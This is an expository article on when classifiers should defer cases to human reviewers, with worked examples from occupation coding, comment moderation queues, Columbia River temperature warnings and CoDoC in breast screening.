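Rare codes need extra attention. The neural network got 78.6% of occupation codes right, but its F1 score averaged over the codes, which gives rare and common occupations equal weight, was 56.0%. An occupation that appears once in 2,000 narratives will be missing from most random samples of 1,000. The Bureau could sample rare codes more heavily and then weight the results to reflect each code's true share.

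A held-back sample also supplies training data that people have coded independently of the model. The Bureau retrains the model every year on past cases, and the training data in the 2017 study already included some codes that an earlier model had assigned. The more codes the model assigns, the more it may learn from its own uncorrected mistakes.

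## Online comments: ordering cases when reviewers' time is fixed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics could choose a threshold and then see how many codes its staff would have to assign. A website with a fixed team of moderators has to start with the number of posts they can review and set the threshold to match. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is about four million posts a month per reviewer, so software has to decide almost all of them.

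Kivlichan and colleagues at Google studied which comments to send to moderators who can read only a fixed share of them. They compared two orders. The common one sends the comments with the highest p first, where p is the model's probability that a comment is toxic (abusive or insulting). The alternative sends the most uncertain comments first, ranking them by p(1 − p), which gives the same order as ranking them by how close p is to 0.5.

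### From capacity to a cut-off

Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments and its moderators can read 500, so the deferral rate α is 5%. The cut-off is then the score of the 500th comment in the queue, which is the 95th percentile of the scores or, in general, the 1 − α quantile.

Both orders use all 500 reviews, but on different comments. Ordering by toxicity might send moderators the comments with p above 0.9. Ordering by uncertainty might send them those with p between 0.3 and 0.7, where p(1 − p) is at least 0.21, and leave the model to remove the comments above 0.9 by itself.

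### What a review adds

Let A be the model's accuracy on all comments and E the review efficiency, the share of deferred comments that the model would have got wrong. Because the study treats moderators as always right, the combined system is correct on every comment the model got right and on every model error that a moderator reads. These errors make up a share E of the deferred comments, and therefore α × E of all comments, so

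combined accuracy = A + α × E.

If the model is 92% accurate, it makes 800 errors on 10,000 comments. With a review efficiency of 40%, the 500 deferred comments include 200 of those errors. Correcting these raises combined accuracy to 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.94 and leaves 600 errors.

Reviewing 500 random comments would catch about 40 errors and raise accuracy only to 92.4%. If all 500 were errors, accuracy would reach 97%. The same amount of work can therefore add from 0.4 to 5 percentage points, depending on the order in which comments are reviewed. Maximum efficiency also falls as capacity grows. With 2,000 reviews it can't exceed 40%, because the model made only 800 errors.

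### Training on Wikipedia, moderating the news

The researchers trained their models on comments written on Wikipedia's discussion pages between 2004 and 2015. They tested the models on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites. The news comments were written later than the training comments and covered different topics, as is usually true of the comments a moderation system receives. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic, compared with only 2.5% of the news comments.

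All the models used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and they produced p in five ways. The first used BERT's probability unchanged. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, averaged ten runs of the model with random parts switched off. The third averaged ten separately trained models. The fourth, SNGP, changed the network so that its confidence takes account of how far a comment is from the training data. The fifth averaged several SNGP models. The researchers trained each version with a standard objective and again with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy comments. They tried eight deferral rates from 0.1% to 20%.

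Plain accuracy was a poor measure of how well the models handled the news comments. With standard training, it rose from about 92% on Wikipedia to more than 96% on the news comments, although the models were much worse at telling toxic news comments from others. Their AUROC, here the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher p than a non-toxic one, fell from 0.97 to about 0.78. A program that called every news comment non-toxic would have been right 97.5% of the time, more often than any of these models. The study therefore relies mainly on AUROC and on AUPRC, a similar measure that is more sensitive to false alarms when toxic comments are rare. It calculates both after moderators have corrected the deferred comments.

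Sending the most uncertain comments first raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, combined AUROC by about 0.01 and combined AUPRC by about 0.05. A gain in efficiency adds to overall accuracy in proportion to the share of comments deferred, which helps to explain why the overall effect is small. At a deferral rate of 1%, 30 points of efficiency add 0.3 points of accuracy, and at 5% they add 1.5.

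On Wikipedia, changing the order improved combined AUROC more than any change of model at every deferral rate. Changing the order also takes far less computation than training ten models. On the news comments, focal loss brought a large gain too. Monte Carlo dropout sometimes had the highest review efficiency but never the best combined AUROC, because its predictions on the comments it did not defer were weaker.

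### Why the toxic-first order catches up

At high deferral rates, sending the most toxic comments first became the more efficient order. With standard training this happened at a rate of about 2% on the news comments and at 10% to 15% on Wikipedia. (One caption in the paper also mentions a brief crossover at 2% on Wikipedia, which conflicts with the others.)

Kivlichan and colleagues attribute the crossover to false alarms outnumbering misses. Every false alarm is a comment the model marked toxic, and the model marks few comments when toxicity is rare. Once moderators can read all the marked comments, the toxic-first order corrects every false alarm. The news comments contain less toxicity, so this takes fewer reviews.

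An invented set of 10,000 comments, again with 800 errors, shows how this works.

| p | Comments | Model's answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 500 | toxic | 125 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 400 | toxic | 190 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 250 | toxic | 150 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 250 | not toxic | 50 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 600 | not toxic | 60 |
| Below 0.1 | 8,000 | not toxic | 225 |

With 500 reviews, the toxic-first order covers the top row and catches 125 errors, while the uncertain-first order covers the two middle rows and catches 200. With 1,500 reviews, the toxic-first order covers the first four rows and part of the fifth, and catches about 525 errors. The uncertain-first order covers everything between 0.1 and 0.9 and catches 450. It catches fewer because it includes 600 comments from the fifth row, where the model is right 90% of the time, and none from the top row, where the model is right 75% of the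 time.

This can't happen if p is calibrated because, by Chow's argument, no order then catches more errors than sorting by uncertainty. In the table, p is too high almost everywhere. Only 40% of the comments with p between 0.5 and 0.7 are toxic. If the site corrected p to match the observed frequencies, it would label those comments non-toxic and sort the queue differently. Uncertain-first would then leave 520 errors after 500 reviews, instead of 600, and 275 after 1,500, the same as toxic-first.

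The study's results fit this explanation. Its calibration plots show that models with standard training were overconfident and that focal loss reduced this. With focal loss, the efficiencies of the two orders didn't cross on Wikipedia and only became equal on the news comments. A drop in the share of toxic comments from 9.6% to 2.5% would by itself make p too high. If nothing else had changed, correcting p would mean dividing the odds by about four, so the most uncertain news comments would be those with an original p near 0.80. A site where toxic-first does better should therefore check its calibration before changing the order.

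### When the toxic-first order is still right

The identity counts a death threat and a mild insult as one error each. A site that cares most about the worst comments might reasonably have people review those with the highest scores, though p measures how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how much harm it does.

The calculation also assumes that the model can remove comments without approval. If only moderators can remove them, every toxic comment they don't read stays up, even when the model's confidence is high. With the table's figures, 500 reviews would then remove 375 toxic comments in toxic-first order and 150 in uncertain-first order. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest mixing the two orders on such sites but didn't test this.

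### When comments arrive as a stream

Comments arrive one at a time, so a site may reuse yesterday's cut-off. If the volume then doubles to 20,000 comments a day while the mix stays the same, the old cut-off sends 1,000 a day to moderators who can read 500.

If the site raises the cut-off, the deferral rate falls to 2.5% and the model alone decides 500 comments that moderators would have read under the old one. If it keeps the cut-off, the queue grows by 500 a day. After five days, 2,500 comments are waiting and each new one waits five days. In the meantime, the site shows or hides the comment according to the model's guess, and most of its readers may have left before a moderator sees it.

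Lykouris and Weng model this problem mathematically. Each post has a lifetime ℓ, the number of periods in which people view it, and an expected loss r for each period in which the software's guess stands. Reviewing a post on arrival would avoid an expected loss of r × ℓ, and reviewing it later would avoid less.

They show that reviewing no posts and sending every post for review both work badly. Suppose one post arrives in each period, and the only reviewer finishes a review in half of the periods. An ideal plan has half the posts reviewed immediately and avoids half of the total loss. With no reviews, the site avoids none of it. If the site sends every post to the reviewer, the queue grows until posts wait longer than their lifetimes, and the reviewer judges posts that nobody views any more. Over a long period, this plan suffers at least two thirds of the total loss. A fixed threshold can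 do as badly as no reviews if every post that arrives falls on the side that isn't sent for review.

Their rule compares the loss that a review would avoid with the length of the queue. It sends a post to reviewers if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime. With two types and a lifetime of 5,000 periods, β is 0.01. A type with an r of 0.4 joins the queue as long as no more than 20 of its kind are waiting, and a type with an r of 0.1 only if there are no more than 5. The standard for review rises as the queue gets longer and falls as it clears, without anyone having to forecast the volume.

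They prove that the extra loss under this rule, compared with an idealised plan, grows roughly with the square root of the longest lifetime. Under the two extremes, it can grow in direct proportion to that lifetime. In a simulation, reviewers' capacity alternated between three quarters of incoming posts for 4,000 periods and a sixth for 1,000. The rule stayed close to the idealised plan at every lifetime tested. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the arrival rates and staffing in each period. This is good evidence for watching the queue itself, although the simulation had only two types of post. The rule also requires the site to know how long people will view each post, and assumes that reviewers are always right.

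Long queues can also stop the software from learning. In another of their examples, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the software has no data on videos yet. Text posts have much longer lifetimes, so more of them are waiting at any time, and the reviewer always takes the next post from the longer queue. With near certainty, no video is ever reviewed, and the software keeps leaving them all up. The remedy is to reserve one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type the software has too little data on. The reserved place serves a similar purpose to the sample that the Bureau of Labor Statistics holds back.

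### Gaps between groups

A queue that works well on average can work badly for some groups of comments. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using 448,000 comments from the same collection of news sites. They trained BERT to detect toxicity and divided the comments into four groups, by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned a Christian identity. Comments that mention Christianity are less often toxic, so a model can learn to treat the mention as a sign that a comment is harmless. Toxic comments that mention it were the smallest group, with 2,446 of the 269,038 training examples, and the model tended to be least accurate on them.

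As the model kept fewer comments, its average accuracy on them rose. In the worst group, accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. The paper plots these results without giving values, but it gives values for a dataset of sentence pairs. When the model kept half of the pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model kept fewer cases.

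Deferral can lower accuracy on a group's remaining comments when the model's mistakes in that group are confident ones. Suppose the model classifies 60 of a group's 100 comments correctly, and the 30 least certain predictions include 20 of the correct ones. Deferring those 30 leaves 40 correct out of 70, so accuracy drops from 60% to 57%. Reviewers would not see a toxic comment that the model confidently classifies as harmless because it mentions a church.

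Jones and colleagues measure accuracy only on the comments the model keeps. If moderators are always right, the identity holds for each group separately, with the group's own deferral rate and review efficiency, so no group's combined accuracy can fall. But the gap in accuracy between groups can widen if moderators correct more errors in groups where the model was already more accurate. A site can check for this by calculating the deferral rate and review efficiency for each group, if it has labels for the groups.

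The researchers also tried a training method that minimises error in the worst-performing group. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any deferral, and the worst group's accuracy then improved as the model deferred more cases. The method needs group labels for the training data, which many sites don't have.

### Other reasons to send a comment to a person

Recent research combines the model's uncertainty with other signals. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let a language model answer that the evidence is inconclusive, for example because a video has no transcript, or that the policy doesn't settle the case. A second, much simpler model uses these answers, along with the language model's probabilities and stated confidence, to predict whether its decision is correct. Cases that lack evidence go to senior reviewers, while cases the policy doesn't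 settle lead the site to rewrite the policy. This division makes sense when reviewers are scarce, because similar cases will keep reaching them until someone clarifies the rule.

The study reports better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than existing confidence scores give, for models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen families, but the savings are doubtful. The researchers use reviewers' wages and the revenue lost when users leave to estimate that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. Under Chow's rule, no yes-or-no question goes to a person if a review costs more than half as much as an error. The printed cost formula makes reviews look more worthwhile because it counts the benefit of each caught error twice, once by removing it from the missed errors and once by subtracting it from the cost of the review. Under that formula, a review pays off once the chance of error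 reaches 32%.

Other systems predict which comments people would disagree about. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, train one network to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. Moderators can adjust how much predicted disagreement triggers a review. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests whether disagreement between AI agents can identify the quarter of hate-speech items that divided human annotators most, and warns that these items are only a stand-in for those that deserve review.

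The distinction matters because people may disagree about a comment that the model labels as the majority would, or all agree about one that it gets wrong. A single moderator is also less likely to settle a divisive comment reliably, as Jung and colleagues found with the cases their system left undecided. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) proposes that the language model should supply reasons to help the human expert on hard cases. If a site can review only 500 comments a day, each divisive comment it reviews takes the place of one that the model may have got wrong.

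## River temperature warnings: when a missed event costs more than a false alarm

The calculation for online comments counted every error equally. That doesn't suit a warning system, where a miss allows the harm the system is meant to prevent and a false alarm only wastes some effort. Yu and colleagues used water temperatures on the Columbia River, in the northwestern United States, to study how deferral changes when one kind of error is worse than the other.

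Water above 18°C can harm Chinook, coho and chum salmon. The study's model uses each day's weather and river flow to estimate p, the probability that the water at The Dalles, in Oregon, is too warm. It combines three methods that each build many decision trees. The researchers trained it on August-to-November days from before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 such days from 2015 onwards, 55% of which were too warm. With a decision boundary of 0.5, it classified 92.7% of the test days correctly.

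This is more a test of the method than a service anyone needs, because the river gauge also measures water temperature. The researchers used those measurements as the right answers. They also withheld the date from the model, and a simpler model given only the month was right on 94.1% of days.

The study uses illustrative costs, not measured ones: 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. The paper's figures imply that the model alone made 30 misses and 58 false alarms, which cost 3,174 in total, or 2.63 a day. Misses account for 3,000 of the total.

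### A band that isn't centred on 0.5

Each day, a manager can give no warning, give a warning or ask for a review. Giving no warning costs 100p on average, because p is the chance of a miss. A warning costs 3(1 − p), and a review costs 1 if the reviewer is always right. A review is therefore cheaper than no warning when p is above 0.01, and cheaper than a warning when p is below 0.667. In general, a person should decide the case when

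review cost / miss cost < p < 1 − review cost / false-alarm cost.

When both errors cost the same, this is Chow's band from t to 1 − t.

Two days with p at 0.05 and 0.95 are both 0.45 from the boundary of 0.5, so the symmetric rule gives them the same priority. On the first day, the model gives no warning, at an expected cost of 5, and a review would lower that cost by 4. On the second day, it gives a warning, at an expected cost of 0.15, and a review would raise that cost by 0.85.

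No single confidence threshold can produce this band, because the relative-confidence threshold θ would have to be 0.98 for days the model calls safe and 0.33 for days it calls too warm. The calculation also works in reverse. An organisation that reviews every day the model scores between 0.05 and 0.80 is acting as if a miss were as bad as 20 reviews and a false alarm as bad as 5.

Hu gives a more general form of the rule and a limit derived earlier by Pietraszek. Reviewing a case can be worthwhile only if the review costs less than the product of the two error costs divided by their sum, which here is 300/103, or about 2.91. When the error costs are equal, the limit is half the cost of an error, as in the character-recognition case.

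Hu's version also lets the penalty for a review depend on the true answer. Suppose a review delays the warning, and the delay carries a penalty of 10 if the water is too warm. The band then shrinks to between 0.011 and 0.154. Above 0.154, warning at once has a lower expected penalty than waiting for a reviewer.

### Which day to review first

The best order of review depends on the model's decision boundary, although the band does not. If the boundary is fixed at 0.5, a review saves most just below it, where the model gives no warning despite an almost even chance of a miss. The saving is 48 at 0.49 but only 0.47 at 0.51, where the model gives a warning.

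If the warning threshold is set to minimize expected cost, the model should warn whenever 3(1 − p) is less than 100p, which is when p is above 3/103, or about 0.029. A review then saves at most about 1.9, when p is at this new threshold.

The ten cases from the Oxford section can stand for ten days. The last two columns give the expected saving from a review.

| p | Place in queue by distance from 0.5 | Saving, model decides at 0.5 | Saving, model decides by cost |
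|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 8 | 3.00 | 1.88 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 6.00 | 1.79 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 9.00 | 1.70 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 14.00 | 1.55 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 34.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 44.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.88 | 5 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 0.97 | 9 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

Suppose a reviewer has time to check three days. With the model's decision threshold at 0.5, the expected cost without reviews is about 120. Reviewing the three days nearest 0.5 lowers it to 41, and reviewing the three with the largest savings lowers it to 28. But moving the threshold to 0.029 lowers it to 18 without any reviews. With the threshold there, reviewing the three days nearest 0.5 lowers the cost to 16, and reviewing the three with the largest savings lowers it to 13.

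Yu and colleagues prove that reviewing the days with the largest expected savings first is optimal under a limited budget, if the probabilities are right. Reviewing one day doesn't change what reviewing another would save, so it is best to continue until the budget runs out or the next saving is no longer positive. In the example, the eighth review saves 0.20 and a ninth would lose 0.64, so an organisation with a quota of nine should leave one review unused.

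### When nobody can state the costs

An organisation that knows a miss is worse than a false alarm, but not by how much, can aim for a standard measure of performance instead. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, note that the most useful predictions to review are centred on a probability of 0.5 when only accuracy counts, but not when the aim is a high F1 score. For F1, the best boundary is half the highest F1 the model can reach, or 0.4 for a model that can reach 0.8.

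The measure still has to count false alarms. Muric and Minton's main formula maximises the number of true positives found within a review budget. A system could satisfy the literal formula by labelling every case positive and sending none for review.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, set separate caps on the share of positives and the share of negatives that go to a person. Together, the caps determine both ends of the band. In one dataset, where 8% of cases were positive, a method with a single 10% cap on all cases deferred 30% of the positives. Separate 10% caps reduced this to 9% and raised the share of positives that the classifier recognised from 46% to 78%.

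These caps limit the number of reviews, though, rather than the number of misses. If reviewers are reliable, sending them positive cases does no harm, so the main reason to cap that share is to control the workload. An organisation worried about misses could limit them more directly by setting a separate error limit for each class, as described in the factory section.

### Results on the Columbia River

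Yu and colleagues compared several rules on the test days, all with the same underlying model and a perfect simulated reviewer.

| Rule | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, boundary at 0.5 | 0% | 2.63 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.00 |
| Model alone, boundary set by cost | 0% | 0.596 |
| Learned risk model | 44% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule | 31% | 0.416 |

Most of the improvement came from moving the boundary, which cut the daily cost from 2.63 to 0.596 without any reviews. Chow's rule lowered it by another 0.18 a day. That reduction totals 217 over the whole test, about the cost of two misses, so a little luck could have changed the result.

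The learned risk model estimates the chance that the first model is wrong, using six kinds of signal, including confidence, disagreement among the trees and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but using it led to higher costs. Applying the rule requires distinguishing a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance on days that look safe, and the risk model was trained on only 1,195 days, about 98 of them with errors. It sent about 157 more days to review than Chow's rule did, which explains most of the difference in cost.

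The learned model's results also show that a count of errors can be misleading. The published figures imply that its reviews caught all 30 misses but only about 7 of the 58 false alarms. Its review efficiency was therefore 7%, and more than half of the errors remained. An earlier rule in the study caught 93% of all errors, but it reviewed three quarters of the days, and its cost of 1.244 a day was higher than the cost of reviewing every day.

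The success of Chow's rule isn't clear evidence for deferring by distance from 0.5, because the paper doesn't print the formula it used for the rule. One of its tables lists only a deferral cost for the rule, which suggests the symmetric version, but according to the text, unequal costs apply in every experiment. The study also compared rules at fixed review rates, where Chow's rule gave different results from selective classification, which normally sorts by confidence. The results would have matched if both had sorted by distance from 0.5.

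The baseline therefore most likely put the model's own probabilities into the cost rule, with a band from 0.01 to 0.667. Its low cost is evidence that a well-calibrated model may not need a separate risk model, but it is little evidence for or against the symmetric rule. Selective classification had the lowest cost when reviewers had to see 30% to 50% of days, so ordering days by confidence may do little harm when people review that many.

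Chow's rule didn't keep its advantage on every model. Across 12 other classifiers, the learned risk model had a lower cost than Chow's rule on six, and so did a simpler correction that used only the confidence and the predicted class. The average difference in cost between the learned model and the simpler correction was too small to separate from chance. Much of the learned model's benefit therefore seems to come from recalibrating safe and warm predictions separately, not from the extra signals. For a classifier deliberately made overconfident, the learned risk model cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566.

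The results also depend on the assumed costs. When a miss cost 5 instead of 100, the learned model cost 0.275 a day, slightly more than the 0.268 for the model alone at 0.5. When a miss cost 10, the learned model's cost was 19% lower than that of the model alone.

### How accurate the reviewer has to be

If the reviewer is right with probability a, a review costs 1 + (1 − a)(100p + 3(1 − p)), because the reviewer can also miss a warm day or raise a false alarm. Suppose the reviewer is right 95% of the time and p is 0.45. A review then costs 3.33 on average, far less than the 45 for no warning but more than the 1.65 for a warning, so a model that decides by cost should give the warning itself. With this reviewer, the band in which the model should defer shrinks to values of p between 0.012 and 0.236. If the reviewer is right less than about 67% of the time, no day is worth reviewing.

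The temperature model is right on 93% of the days that the learned risk model defers, so reviewers must be right more often than that on those days to raise overall accuracy. In simulations, overall accuracy was 92.7% without reviews, 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time.

The break-even point is very different when measured in cost. The learned model cost 0.567 a day with perfect reviewers and 1.994 with reviewers who were right 70% of the time, so each percentage point of reviewer error adds about 0.048 a day. At that rate, deferral would still cost less than the model alone with its boundary at 0.5, even if reviewers were right only 57% of the time. But to beat the model alone with its boundary set by cost, reviewers would have to be right 99.4% of the time.

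When the rule took the simulated reviewers' 70% accuracy into account, it sent fewer days to review and the cost fell from 1.994 to 1.563. That is still well above the cost of 0.596 from moving the boundary. The simulated reviewers made mistakes equally often on warm and cool days. Real reviewers who know how serious a miss is might choose to warn more often, which would lower the cost of their errors. The next section covers rules fitted to what real reviewers get right.

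### Ten other rivers

The researchers then applied the same model, unchanged, to ten other river stations. Its error rate ranged from 34% to 83%, but it was often confident when it was wrong, so Chow's rule deferred only 8% to 36% of days. The rule was never the lowest-cost option at these stations.

The study had a separate safeguard for this. It flagged any day whose weather and flow were further from the average training day than those of 95% of the training days, allowing for how the measurements vary together. It then raised the estimated chance of error for flagged days to at least 0.5. This made the expected cost of an error at least 50 without a warning and at least 1.5 with one. Both are more than the cost of a review, so flagged days went to a person.

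The detector flagged every day at all ten stations, so a person had to review everything, at a cost of 1 a day. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, this option had the lowest cost at eight stations. At the other two, on the Clearwater and Snake rivers, a method that learns when to defer had a lower cost.

This is a safe fallback, but it doesn't help choose which days to review. When the researchers fixed the share of reviews at 50% and set reviewer accuracy at 95%, the daily cost was 1.773 for the learned model with the detector, 1.778 for Chow's rule and 1.865 for the model alone. Several stations had no days above 18°C in the season, so never giving a warning there would have had zero cost, and some local temperature records would have shown this.

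### Why distance from the boundary misses unfamiliar data

A model can be likely to err for two reasons. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model can't separate the classes well, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything in the training data. Distance from 0.5 measures ambiguity. A p of 0.98 means that nearly all similar training days were too warm, but it doesn't show whether any training days were really similar.

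A decision tree, for example, sorts days with a series of tests, such as whether the flow is below a certain level. Suppose the lowest flow threshold in the tree is 80,000 cubic feet per second, and nearly all the training days below it were warm. A small, cold river with a flow of 500 gets the same result on every flow test as a low-flow day on the Columbia, so the tree may be just as confident that it is warm. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko, 2020) describes this behaviour in boosted trees, a type the river model also uses. Outside the range of the training data, these trees repeat the prediction for the nearest training cases.

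Malinin and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could separate familiar cases from cases taken from an unrelated dataset. For single classifiers on eight tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.29 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and anything lower means the model tended to be more confident about the unrelated data. Disagreement among ten separately trained models did much better on most tasks, with a range of 0.74 to 0.99. But it was worse than ordinary uncertainty at finding errors on familiar data, so an organisation that faces both problems needs both measures.

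The effect doesn't always go the same way. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) suggests that unfamiliar cases can also land in parts of a boosted tree where the training classes were mixed, which lowers confidence.

Studies of neural networks disagree in a similar way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a common type of network is almost always highly confident on inputs far from its training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds instead that predictions on such inputs often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input.

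Even that drift may not send a case to a reviewer, because the best guess without any input is roughly the share of positives in the training data, which may not be near 0.5. In the river study, that share was 70%. If a network fell back on a p of 0.70, just above the band, it would issue a warning on every unfamiliar day without human review.

Deferral can stop helping when images are degraded. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite images with and without artificial cloud, noise and blur. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. As the images got worse, this gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models deferral lowered accuracy on the remaining predictions. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet the models remained overconfident. Temperature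 scaling fitted on clean images made almost no difference under cloud. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports the same pattern as data becomes less like the training set, in tests that include cancer images from a different hospital system.

Confidence can still be useful when a model is applied in a new place. In *ShadowTransfer* (2026), models that find shadows in overhead images made more errors at a given level of confidence in cities they hadn't trained on, mainly on actual shadow pixels. But confidence still ranked their predictions well enough that a stricter threshold restored the quality seen in familiar cities. That wasn't true of the heavily clouded images.

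A detector like the one in the river study can also miss changes in the river, because it checks only the inputs. Suppose a dam upstream starts releasing colder water from deeper in its reservoir. The weather and the flow look the same as before, so neither the model's confidence nor the detector would register the change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes the same problem, in which outcomes change while inputs do not, and measures how slowly checks on actual outcomes reveal it. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed by 2.5%, monitoring detected the change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks. After a 5% change, recalibrating on newly labelled cases restored precision to 0.913, but only by roughly halving the share of cases the system decided alone. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system deferred every case.

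## Breast screening: deferring where clinicians do better than the model

A model is likely to get cases with scores near 0.5 wrong, but a person may do no better on them. For example, dense tissue on a mammogram can hide a tumour from both a model and a radiologist.

Suppose a radiologist has time to read 100 of 200 mammograms, which fall into two groups. The figures are invented.

| Group | Images | Model right | Radiologist right | Gain if the radiologist decides |
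|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense tissue | 100 | 70 | 71 | 1 |
| Small calcium deposits | 100 | 85 | 97 | 12 |

If the model's probabilities are calibrated, it is less confident about the dense images, so a confidence rule defers those. This raises the total number of correct answers from 155 to 156, while deferring the other images would raise it to 167. Choosing by review efficiency would also pick the wrong group, because the model gets 30% of the dense images wrong, compared with 15% of the others. The gain from deferring a case is the person's chance of being right minus the model's, and confidence measures only the model's.

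### Learning where clinicians do better

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe a system called CoDoC that estimates both. Most of the team worked at Google and DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in July 2023. CoDoC sits on top of an existing diagnostic model and works as follows:

1. Collect past cases with three facts about each: the model's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient turned out to have the disease.
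2. Fix the decision boundary, the score above which the model's answer is yes.
3. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the system finds. Specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, gets a weight of 1 − λ.
4. For each score, calculate how much the weighted total would change if the clinician decided instead of the model.
5. Smooth the result across neighbouring scores.
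6. Defer new cases whose scores fall where the clinician does better.

The system takes no images as input. It typically needs a few hundred cases for training, according to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023). This suits hospitals, which usually can't alter a diagnostic model they have bought.

This example illustrates the calculation with invented data for 100 women with cancer and 1,000 without. The decision boundary is 0.5. λ is also 0.5, so with ten times as many healthy women, one missed cancer counts as much as ten false alarms. Below the boundary, the model clears everyone, so a clinician can help by finding cancers and do harm by recalling healthy women. Above it, the model recalls everyone, so a clinician can help by clearing healthy women and do harm by missing cancers. The last column measures the gain in units of false alarms.

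| Model's score | Cancers | Found by clinician | Healthy women | Recalled by clinician | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 700 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 8 | 5 | 120 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 60 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 50 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 17 | 40 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.8 or more | 50 | 47 | 30 | 20 | −20 |

CoDoC would defer cases that the model scores from 0.2 to 0.6 to a clinician. The combined system then finds 89 cancers with 115 false alarms. The model alone finds 80 with 120 false alarms, and the clinician alone finds 84 with 105. Ranges centred on 0.5 do worse. Deferring from 0.4 to 0.6 loses 35 of the 95 points gained over the model alone, and deferring from 0.2 to 0.8 loses 10.

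Some errors are worse than others, which helps shift the band here as it did in the river example. But the band can be off-centre even when all errors count the same, because it also depends on the clinician's accuracy, which may not vary symmetrically around a score of 0.5.

Smoothing matters because cancers are rare. A narrow band of scores may contain only two or three, and one cancer caught by chance would make the clinician look better there. An alternative is to try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair with the best combined result, but with little data many pairs tie. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two approaches performed almost identically on large datasets, but that smoothing did better on a small one from New York.

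### Results on past mammograms

In UK screening, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle the case. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. They fitted the system on the records of other women from the same UK dataset. One version of CoDoC could defer to the first reader alone and another to the full double reading. They tuned each version once for sensitivity and once for specificity.

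| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

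The last row shows the most impressive result, slightly beating double reading on both measures while cutting the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary puts the reduction in false positives at 25%, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%.

Some of the other gains came with losses, and the paper counts a result as "non-inferior" if it is at most five percentage points worse. When CoDoC was paired with the first reader and tuned for sensitivity, it found about 41 more cancers than that reader alone but raised about 250 more false alarms. When tuned for specificity, it needed only 0.15 human readings per woman, and the paper calls it more accurate than double reading. However, it found 64.4% of the cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, a difference of about 13 women.

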